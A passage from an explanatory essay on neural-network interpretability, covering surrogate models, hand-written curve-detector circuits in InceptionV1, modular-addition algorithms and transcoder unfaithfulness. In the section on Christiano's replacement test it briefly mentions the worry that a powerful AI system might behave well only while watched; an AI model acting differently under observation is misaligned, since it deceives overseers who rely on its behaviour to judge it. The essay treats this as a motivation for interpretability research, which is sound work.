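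Rudin also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name suits ProPublica's model well, but it is too narrow for a surrogate that someone has tested by changing the inputs, because such a surrogate also describes what would happen if the inputs were different.

### False models that still explain

Philosophers of science have defended surrogates against the complaint that they are wrong by pointing out that many good scientific models are wrong too. The ideal gas law treats a gas as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods", and *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) applies the idea to opaque models. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*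 (2022) goes further and argues that scientists ought to leave details out, since too much information hides the pattern. *Idealization and Explainable AI* defends LIME on similar grounds, because it drops the inputs that hardly matter and highlights the ones that determine the output.

This answers the objection that these models are false, but many false models are simply bad. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification put too much blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

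*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard way to tell harmless distortions from harmful ones, using Michael Strevens's work as an example. On this view, a distortion is harmless if it affects only details that make no difference to the thing being explained. The five-kilometre limit in the nitrogen model was harmful because people wanted to know where the pollution came from, and the limit changed the answer. The gas law ignores the size of the molecules, which is harmless at ordinary pressures because their size has almost no effect. Physicists also know from their theory of molecules why the law becomes inaccurate when a gas is very dense.

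Whether a surrogate explains a network depends on the question. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a smaller loan would have been approved. The network's internal steps don't matter for that question, and a bank can check the surrogate's answer by running the network on the altered application, so the idealisation defence works. It fails when a researcher wants to know how the network arrives at its decisions. A surrogate fitted only to outputs leaves out the network's steps, so Frosst and Hinton's tree distorts what the researcher is trying to explain.

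Fitted surrogates differ from the gas law in another way, even for questions about outputs. Someone who derived the formula 2x1 − x2 from the small network's parameters knows where it stops working, while someone who fitted it to outputs for inputs between 0 and 5 has to find out by testing other inputs. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) argues that most surrogates in use lack rigorous assurances of this kind, and Sullivan concludes that the leading methods for scoring the importance of inputs, the family LIME belongs to, do not yet meet the standard for good idealisations.

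### Did the network lack an explanation?

Erasmus and colleagues reject an assumption that both sides have shared so far, that a network has no explanation until somebody builds a translation. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. One can explain why it put a particular image in a particular class by listing all its weights and connections, the values of the pixels and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and then deducing the result. This counts as an explanation on Carl Hempel's classic account, in which a phenomenon is explained when a description of it follows from laws and particular facts. Adding premises makes the deduction harder to follow but doesn't stop it from being a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues make the same case for three other accounts, two of them based on causes and mechanisms, and conclude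 that complexity makes a network's explanation harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable.

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better. The new explanation may be local. For example, a network that outputs the absolute value of a number has the simpler description "the output equals the input" for positive numbers. An explanation may also be approximate, and LIME's are usually both local and approximate. A tree fitted to a whole network is global and approximate, and Erasmus and colleagues see a limit to its usefulness. As the tree grows to match the network more closely, it loses the benefit of leaving things out, and its only remaining advantage is that some people find trees more familiar.

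Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out an account of explanation on which complexity does matter. According to Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, explain the tides, the planets and the flight of a cannonball. The mammogram network does one narrow job and needs an enormous number of premises to do it, so on Kitcher's account it explains very little. Prasetya concludes that networks are not explainable in this sense.

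Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation which unifies little is a poor explanation but still an explanation. They add that Kitcher's standard applies to whole theories, and that research on networks has methods that work across many cases, such as approximating networks with trees. The first point is fair, but it relies on a very low standard for explanation. The second is weaker, because applying one procedure to a hundred networks produces a hundred different trees rather than a small set of premises from which all the networks' outputs follow.

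Prasetya's objection helps the defenders of translation. If explanations improve as they need fewer premises, then a short formula such as 2x1 − x2 is a better explanation of the outputs it covers than a long list of parameters, as well as an easier one. Prasetya also allows an exception if someone can derive a network's weights from a smaller set of principles. It is hard to maintain that translation explains nothing, because for Erasmus and colleagues it makes an existing explanation usable, and on Kitcher's account an accurate and much shorter translation improves the explanation itself.

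Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, disputes the starting point instead. Hempel required laws to be general, and one network's weights are particular facts, so deducing an output from them is not an explanation in Hempel's sense. Páez adds that nobody can verify which parameters a network uses. That is true for outsiders to a proprietary system, but anyone who has the network's files can read the parameters. Páez also argues that a LIME explanation or a fitted tree would not count as an explanation by Erasmus and colleagues' own standard, because they hold that explanations must be true, and surrogates, as Rudin says, are always false somewhere.

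Páez drops the demand for truth and asks whether a surrogate is true enough for people to use the system successfully. A less drastic solution is to state the surrogate's range and error along with it. For example, with x1 at 0 and x2 between 4 and 12, a line with a slope of −0.8 is never more than 0.8 away from the network's output. This statement is true, unlike the claim that the output falls by 0.8 for every unit of x2, and it helps to explain why the output is lower when x2 is 10 than when it is 5.

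## Curve detectors rewritten by hand

LIME, the soft decision tree and ProPublica's linear model all got their weights from a fitting procedure, which works whether or not anyone knows how the original does its job. A team at OpenAI instead studied a small part of an image classifier until they believed they understood it, and then one of them, Chris Olah, wrote a substitute by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the result.

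### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The classifier, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron has a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, said the network had about 10,000 neurons and that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Ten neurons in one of the early layers each respond to curves facing a particular way.

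The network was trained only to name what is in a photograph, not to detect curves, so the team first had to establish that these neurons really detect curves. The companion article *Curve Detectors* describes how Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. The neuron had responded most strongly to images with curves. The team also drew artificial curves and found that the response depended heavily on their orientation but little on their colour or brightness.

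The label "curve detector" is still a slight simplification. The team estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's total output across the dataset. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, including subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also greatly change the neuron's response.

### From edges to curves

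Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the algorithm that the team read off the weights:

1. Gabor filters respond to edges between light and dark, each at its own angle.
2. Groups of Gabor filters feed rough line detectors.
3. The rough line detectors feed better line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. Lines and early curves feed the ten final curve detectors.

At every stage, a detector has positive weights on the earlier detectors that match the tangent of its own shape at each point. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds that a final curve detector has negative weights on early curve detectors that face the opposite way.

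A toy version with invented weights shows why this works. Suppose a unit should respond to an arch. It receives input from three edge detectors at each of three positions. Each detector outputs 1 if there is an edge with its slope at that position and 0 otherwise.

| Position | Rising edge | Flat edge | Falling edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Top | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right side | −1 | −1 | +1 |

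The unit adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. An arch rises on the left, is flat at the top and falls on the right, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2. A straight horizontal line that touches only the top position gives 1 − 1 = 0. A bowl falls on the left and rises on the right, which gives −2 − 1 = −3, and the ReLU turns this into 0. Turning the arrangement upside down gives a unit that responds to bowls.

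InceptionV1 contains the same kind of symmetry. The ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the detectors that feed them. The real circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but Shah estimates that the symmetry cuts what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters. That is still far too many to keep in mind, but the team could remember the rule for setting the weights.

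Olah put the rule into a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The 100 lines of code that Lillicrap and Kording discuss instead leave the weights to be learned in training.

### Testing the circuit inside the network

Cammarata and colleagues first compared how the artificial and natural curve neurons responded to drawn curves. The responses were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations.

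They also ran a preliminary experiment inside InceptionV1. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reports the figures in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a set of notes on a funder's request for research proposals. Setting the outputs of the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing those neurons with the hand-written circuit recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Neel Nanda, who also works on reverse-engineering networks, later wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, which overstates the result Christiano reports.

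One likely reason for the shortfall is that Olah's version worked in greyscale and, unlike the original, handled colours and textures poorly. Most ImageNet photographs are in colour, so the later layers must often have received different signals from those they were trained on.

Fitting would have found decent weights for a surrogate like Frosst and Hinton's tree even if nobody knew how to recognise a digit. Olah set this circuit's weights by hand, without looking at the originals. If his account of the mechanism had been badly wrong, nothing in the procedure would have corrected it, and the circuit would probably have failed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he calls being able to hand-write the weights "a very high standard for understanding systems".

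Olah's hand-written circuit uses InceptionV1's architecture and builds curves through the same stages, so researchers can compare the two at intermediate layers as well as at the end. This partly answers the objection that the circuit shows knowledge of curves rather than of the network, since an engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 might also write a curve detector. That engineer would also have had no standard solution to copy, because *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves in natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision.

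### Christiano's replacement test

Christiano thinks researchers should aim to understand parts of a network so well that they can replace them without making the network perform worse. He thinks a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than people have for anything else they think they know about neural networks. This matters to him because he worries that a powerful AI system might behave well only while people are watching. A reasonably complete account of how the system works would reveal that, but he thinks the main obstacle is that researchers almost never properly understand even a small part.

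He nevertheless has several reservations about the curve experiment. The sample was so small that the recovery might be partly noise. He doubts it was all noise, but the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

He also doubts that recovering half of the loss means much. Zeroing a neuron may do far more harm than retraining the network without it, because the later layers still depend on its output. A very crude substitute might therefore undo much of the damage.

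This effect is large in the network with thirteen parameters, where unit h2 outputs x1 − x2 + 10. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 5, zeroing h2 lowers the network's output by 10 on average. Replacing h2 with the constant 10, which ignores both inputs, leaves an average error of only 1.67. A substitute that contains no information about what h2 responds to has therefore recovered five-sixths of the loss. A constant would probably recover less for the curve neurons, since the one that Cammarata studied most closely outputs zero about 89% of the time. A crude edge detector might recover more, and without such a comparison nobody can say how much of the recovered half came from Olah's understanding of curves.

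Curve detectors may also be among the easiest parts of the network to understand, and Christiano suspects that replacing even one randomly chosen neuron would be much harder. The rotational symmetry helped a great deal, and Shah asks whether networks that process language have anything like it.

Most of Christiano's proposals would make the test easier to pass in full. He would let researchers replace a neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons, instead of setting individual weights in a copy of the original architecture. A programmer could then write ordinary code to measure how an edge bends, and would have a much better chance of matching or beating the original. The function has to be efficient because a large enough lookup table could reproduce any neuron on a given set of images without explaining it. He would also accept a replacement for a curve detector in a single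 orientation.

Christiano would also drop the rule against looking at the original network. Olah avoided looking so that he could not cheat, but Christiano thinks researchers learn more if they keep comparing the two versions and work out why they differ. Someone then has to judge whether the researcher understands the final version or only patched it until it matched. Each patch made only because it removes an observed error brings the method closer to fitting a surrogate.

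### Attempts to finish the job

Christiano recommended "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for people entering the field, and thought the team could predictably get cleaner results just by spending more time on it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. Nanda's list includes measuring how much performance a hand-coded version with colour could recover, hand-coding other circuits, and applying a stricter test, causal scrubbing, to the team's account of the curve circuit. Nanda explains that few people took up such problems because most of the field had moved on to language models.

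The ten neurons do not cover all orientations evenly, and *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for features spread over several neurons. The search used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Gorton found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the ten neurons. Replacing all of the layer's curve detection would mean replacing these as well, and a researcher who examines one neuron at a time would miss them.

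Size is another difficulty. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had understood really carefully probably had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

### What a successful replacement would settle

If someone finished the hand-written circuit and InceptionV1 performed as well with it as with the original, the score alone would not show that anyone understood the circuit, because copying the original weights back into place would score just as well. Researchers can also train a replacement part to imitate the original, as they do with transcoders in language models, and get a good match that still needs explaining. Evidence of understanding comes from the score together with how the author arrived at the weights.

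With that condition met, the complaint that the substitute is as opaque as the original is weak, because the author can say what every group of weights is for. The circuit has 50,000 parameters, too many for a person to work through by hand, and it is not linear. The defenders of translation asked for few parameters, but a short rule that generates many parameters seems to work nearly as well.

The complaint that people understand only the substitute is harder to answer. A hand-written circuit inside the network has to supply signals that the later layers can use, which is a more demanding test than matching the network's final answers from outside. But equal accuracy does not guarantee that the outputs closely match, so a careful test would compare them image by image. And if the substitute may be any efficient function, even a perfect match does not mean that it uses the same mechanism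 as the original.

Some of this evidence has to come from the original network. Olah and colleagues point out that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In an example from Olah's talk, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks elsewhere in InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals. The team also says it does not understand the role of many smaller weights in the curve detectors. A hand-written circuit that left those weights out and lost no accuracy would show that they hardly matter for classifying photographs, but one that recovers half of the loss leaves open the possibility that they do matter.

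Replacing the curve detectors can only partly explain why the network has them, by showing how much they contribute to accuracy. Olah and colleagues traced the detectors' outputs forward and found that later neurons use them to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The team also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet. This suggests something about photographs, or about the task of classifying them, leads networks to develop curve detectors, although the team calls its evidence on this point anecdotal.

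## A network that adds numbers on a clock face

Olah's hand-written curve circuit still had 50,000 parameters and recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Defenders of translation have a better example from a simpler task, in which researchers reduced a trained network to a five-term formula.

The task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. Clocks do this with a modulus of 12, which is why three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with about 227,000 parameters, to do it with a modulus of 113. The network takes two numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. It receives the numbers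 as arbitrary symbols, so it starts with no information that 5 comes after 4.

The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly learned those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, where P is the modulus. The number a is at the angle wa, with w = 2πk/P (2π is a full turn). The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times counting from 0 to P goes round the circle. The point for a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).

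Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network works with coordinates instead of angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

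cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For a prime modulus, this happens only if c is the correct remainder. The last step is also linear, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for any given c. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results, each with its own weight α:

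score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and k = 1, so that each step round the circle is 51.4 degrees. Five steps and four steps make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn and 102.9 degrees, or two steps. The answer is 2. These are the scores for all seven possible answers, with every α set to 1:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
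| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to find the correct answer, but that answer scores only 0.38 higher than 1 and 3. At k = 2 the next-highest scores belong to 5 and 6, so adding the two rows widens the gap to 1.60. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the next-highest scores would be 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a tiny error anywhere in the network could change the result.

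### Keeping and removing frequencies

A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents its input numbers almost entirely with six of them and uses only five in its later parts: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They also found the products from the identities in the activity of its neurons. At frequency 14, for example, one combination of neurons computes roughly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the identity requires.

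The network produces about 1.4 million scores, 113 for every pair. The five-term formula, with five fitted weights, accounts for 95% of their variation. The researchers then changed the network in several ways and measured its loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
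| Replace the scores with the five-term formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the neurons' sine and cosine signals at the five frequencies | 5.27 |

Without its five frequencies, the network does worse than spreading its guesses evenly over all 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. This is much stronger evidence than the curve experiment provided. The formula recovers more than all of the loss, whereas a crude substitute might have recovered much of it in the curve experiment.

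The improvement means that the formula is not an exact copy of the network. The 5% of variation it leaves out slightly harms the network's performance, and anyone predicting how confident the network is about a particular pair of numbers would have to include it.

The formula has few parameters and its output is a weighted sum, so it meets both conditions in the defenders' reply. But as Lipton warned about linear models, some of the complexity has moved into the inputs, which are now cosines that someone had to discover. Running the formula by hand for one pair would be tedious, because it requires working out 565 cosines. People can still understand this translation from the short argument that all five terms reach their maximum together at the correct answer, whatever a and b are.

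### The clock and the pizza

An even shorter translation of this network is "add the two numbers and keep the remainder." It predicts nearly all the network's answers, and anyone can work it out on paper. But it only restates the task, so it would be just as accurate for any other network that had learned modular addition, however that network worked.

Such networks can differ inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add two numbers with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the result. The other had its attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy.

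Zhong and colleagues call the method that uses trigonometric identities the clock algorithm. It multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which ordinary attention can do. Fixed attention can only add them, so a network with fixed attention needs another method, which they call the pizza algorithm. That algorithm starts from the point halfway between a and b, inside the circle.

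An ordinary clock face shows how this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 2 and 2 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre to the 2. On a clock, 9 and 7 also make 4, and their midpoint lies on the same line, extended through the centre towards the 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. To treat the two halves of a line alike it needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score at one frequency is

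|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock formula. The distance is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, and the midpoint then can't identify their sum. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A modulus of 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several frequencies, which have different opposite pairs. When the researchers left the network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

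Two main tests distinguished the algorithms. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend on a − b, and this dependence was much stronger in the network with fixed attention than in the other. A pizza network should also respond identically to small changes in the coordinates of either number. The two responses were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the other. With a single circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for 75%.

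These two algorithms do not describe every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles.

In the earlier example of a risk score, running the original on people outside the records would have exposed the wrong surrogate. Here, both networks answer all 3,481 possible pairs correctly, so no further input could distinguish them. If researchers check only the chosen answers, a translation can therefore have perfect fidelity on every possible input and still describe the wrong algorithm. The full set of scores provides more evidence, but even the scores can mislead.

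### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

After attention, a transformer passes its signals through an MLP layer, which here has 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. had both described what went into this layer and what came out, but neither group could say how the neurons turned one into the other. They had confirmed the result by running the network on every pair of numbers.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the missing step for pizza networks. The midpoint of a and b lies at half the angle of their sum, so the layer has to double that angle. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, which sets the direction it responds to most. Its weights towards the possible answers follow a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Suppose there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle.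 Adding up their contributions would then give an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the whole circle, from −π to π. The layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by summing the areas of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the curve's value at φ, and the neuron's weights determine its width.

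A few rectangles are enough to approximate the integral closely. For the correct answer, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, and sixteen would give between 0.65 and 0.69. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the 512 neurons share four main frequencies and are not perfectly spaced, and the error is between 3% and 5%. The integral therefore accounts for most of what this layer of about 130,000 parameters does.

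Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's complete scores and the pizza formula for 86%. Choosing between the algorithms by this fit would give the wrong answer, because this network has fixed attention and finds its answers by the pizza method. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also contain a smaller wave at twice the main frequency. This wave adds most to the correct answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weakest, so the combined scores look like those of a clock.

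### Better explanations and shorter proofs

Yip and colleagues could have verified the layer by running every pair of numbers through it, as others had, but they regard that as showing no understanding. They take their standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which measures an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network.

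The proof has to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Running the network on every input is always a valid proof, but it is as long as possible and uses no explanation. Someone who knows how the network works can skip many of the cases. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof must use the worst case, so gaps and mistakes in the explanation lower the accuracy it can guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tested this on transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with almost 17 million possible inputs. These networks have no MLP layer. They give far more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever receives the most attention. The researchers trained 151 of them and wrote 102 kinds of proof, including these:

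| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker, and some proofs of similar length guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs that simplified the attention step in the same way, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplification fitted the network more closely.

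This approach gives defenders of translation their best answer to the complaint that people understand only the simpler network, because the guarantee applies to the original network, with its actual parameters. A false explanation of how the original works might be easy to follow and might even match its outputs, but it would not lead to a short proof of high accuracy.

Without running every pair through the pizza network, Yip and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error in the rectangles of 48% to 70%, depending on the main frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative, but the true error is 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to errors cancelling between neighbouring rectangles, which they do not fully understand. In a larger set of 151 pizza networks, only 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, so the account does not fit all of them equally well.

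A proof can also be weak for a reason that has little to do with the explanation. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, they had to assume that the small errors added up in the worst possible way. This made the guarantee worthless, although the real errors stayed small. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, a good explanation could still score badly on this test.

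*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a tight guarantee requires accuracy and a short proof requires simplicity. The main obstacle to using these proofs on larger networks is the labour of writing them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have so far written them by hand. It proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders that Gorton used to look for curve detectors.

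### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms, and those learned by networks without attention, are versions of one method. This matters because an explanation of one network may be useless for the next if small changes in design produce entirely different algorithms. The method resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle. The correct answer is the one that groups from different frequencies have in common.

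This account also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies would be enough for the same chance.

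A second paper by much the same group goes further and disputes that trained networks use the clock algorithm at all. On the clock account, attention adds the angles before the signals reach the neurons, so those signals, plotted as points, should lie on a circle. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that the points fill a disc, as midpoints do. This was true of hundreds of networks, including the one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. The only exceptions were networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their coordinates first. These learned a different shape, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

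The comparison is mainly about shapes, and Zhong and colleagues' two networks did differ in how strongly their scores depended on a − b. But if the new account is right, researchers were wrong about how one of the best-studied networks in the field adds numbers, despite excellent results in the ablations. Those results are still valid evidence of which frequencies the network needs. But clocks and pizzas use the same frequencies, so removing and restoring them could not show how the network combined them.

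*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account so far, though for a simpler network without attention. The network has 512 neurons, adds modulo 23 and uses all 11 frequencies. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, and He and colleagues compare the sum of these signals to a majority vote in which most of the noise cancels. They prove that some noise must remain in an idealised version of the network. The correct answer gets a large bonus, and the remainders of 2a and 2b each get a bonus half as large. For 5 + 9, the network should therefore favour 14, followed by 10 and 18, whereas the rule "add and keep the remainder" predicts only the 14.

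The same account explains why replacing the ReLUs in the trained network with |x| or x² leaves accuracy at 100%, while replacing them with x or x³ reduces it to about 4%, which is no better than guessing. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel because the neurons' phases are spread evenly. Only the |x| terms, which have the same value for x and −x, affect the answer.

### What the weights alone did not show

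The formula explains why the network correctly adds pairs that were not in its training data, which nobody could have told from the 227,000 parameters alone. The formula's peak is at the correct answer for every pair, including the 70% left out of training.

Working out the network's method also changed what researchers knew about grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested the network at each stage of training, first with only its five final frequencies and then with those frequencies removed. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the circular method, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only when it then lost what it had memorised. The jump had looked sudden because the usual measures did not detect the method while it was forming.

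The formula does not explain why training arrives at circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find a method just because it solves the task, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training pairs. For their simpler network, He and colleagues answer part of the question. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which grow at different speeds during training. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out strong and whose input and output waves are already nearly aligned. Different random starting weights would have produced different frequencies.

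Modular addition may seem too convenient an example, since mathematicians already had a simple description of it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication also uses the addition method, with only a few frequencies, once the numbers are relabelled. Under the usual labels, such networks had appeared to use every frequency at once, which made a translation look much less promising. The new labels are exponents. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. The number 2 comes from 3² and 6 comes from 3³, so their product comes from 3⁵, which leaves 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. A network that seems to have no short translation may only need a different description of its inputs, although it is far from clear that large models can be shortened in this way.

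## Toy networks whose true mechanism is known

Researchers who studied the addition networks had to infer how each one worked, and some may have been wrong. When a person sets a network's weights by hand, its mechanism is known, so researchers can train a translation of the network and compare the two directly. In two very small cases, they found translations that matched the original outputs closely or perfectly but computed them differently.

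Both translations are transcoders. A transcoder is a wide layer of units that researchers train to reproduce the output of one layer of a network, with a penalty for each active unit. The penalty is meant to make the transcoder easier to understand, since a person can examine three active units more easily than three hundred. In both cases, it also made the transcoder's mechanism less like the true one.

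### A unit that memorises one input

The network in Olah's note on unfaithfulness takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses the identity from the pizza algorithm, with two ReLU units for each output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoder learned these same units with only small errors.

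Olah then repeated one list, p, throughout the training data. It begins with three ones, and the rest of its numbers are zero. When p made up 5% of the training inputs, the transcoder developed an extra unit with the output

ReLU(λ(x1 + x2 + x3) − b)

which it added equally to y1, y2 and y3. The constants λ and b are set so that the unit responds to p and reproduces it. The original has no such unit and treats p like any other list.

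The extra unit appears because active units are penalised. On p, the true mechanism needs three active units, one for each 1 in the input, while the memorising unit can replace all three. That means two fewer active units every time p appears, or 0.1 fewer per training input on average. Olah found that the unit forms only if an input repeats and the penalty is present, and that whether it forms depends on the product of the penalty per unit and how often the input appears. This makes sense, because the memorising unit reduces the total penalty in proportion to that product.

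Once p is memorised, the three ordinary units must stay silent on it. Only ReLU(x1) copies x1 correctly when x1 is the only non-zero number and ignores x2 and x3 when they occur alone, but it outputs 1 on p. No single unit can therefore meet all three requirements. In Olah's transcoder, the weights of the three units had shifted so that they stayed silent on p, which must cause errors on other lists unless further units correct them. Memorising p is therefore worthwhile only if p is common enough or the penalty is strong enough.

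The transcoder is right about p itself but can be wrong about similar lists. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, and the ordinary units stay silent:

| x1, x2, x3 | Original | Memorising unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

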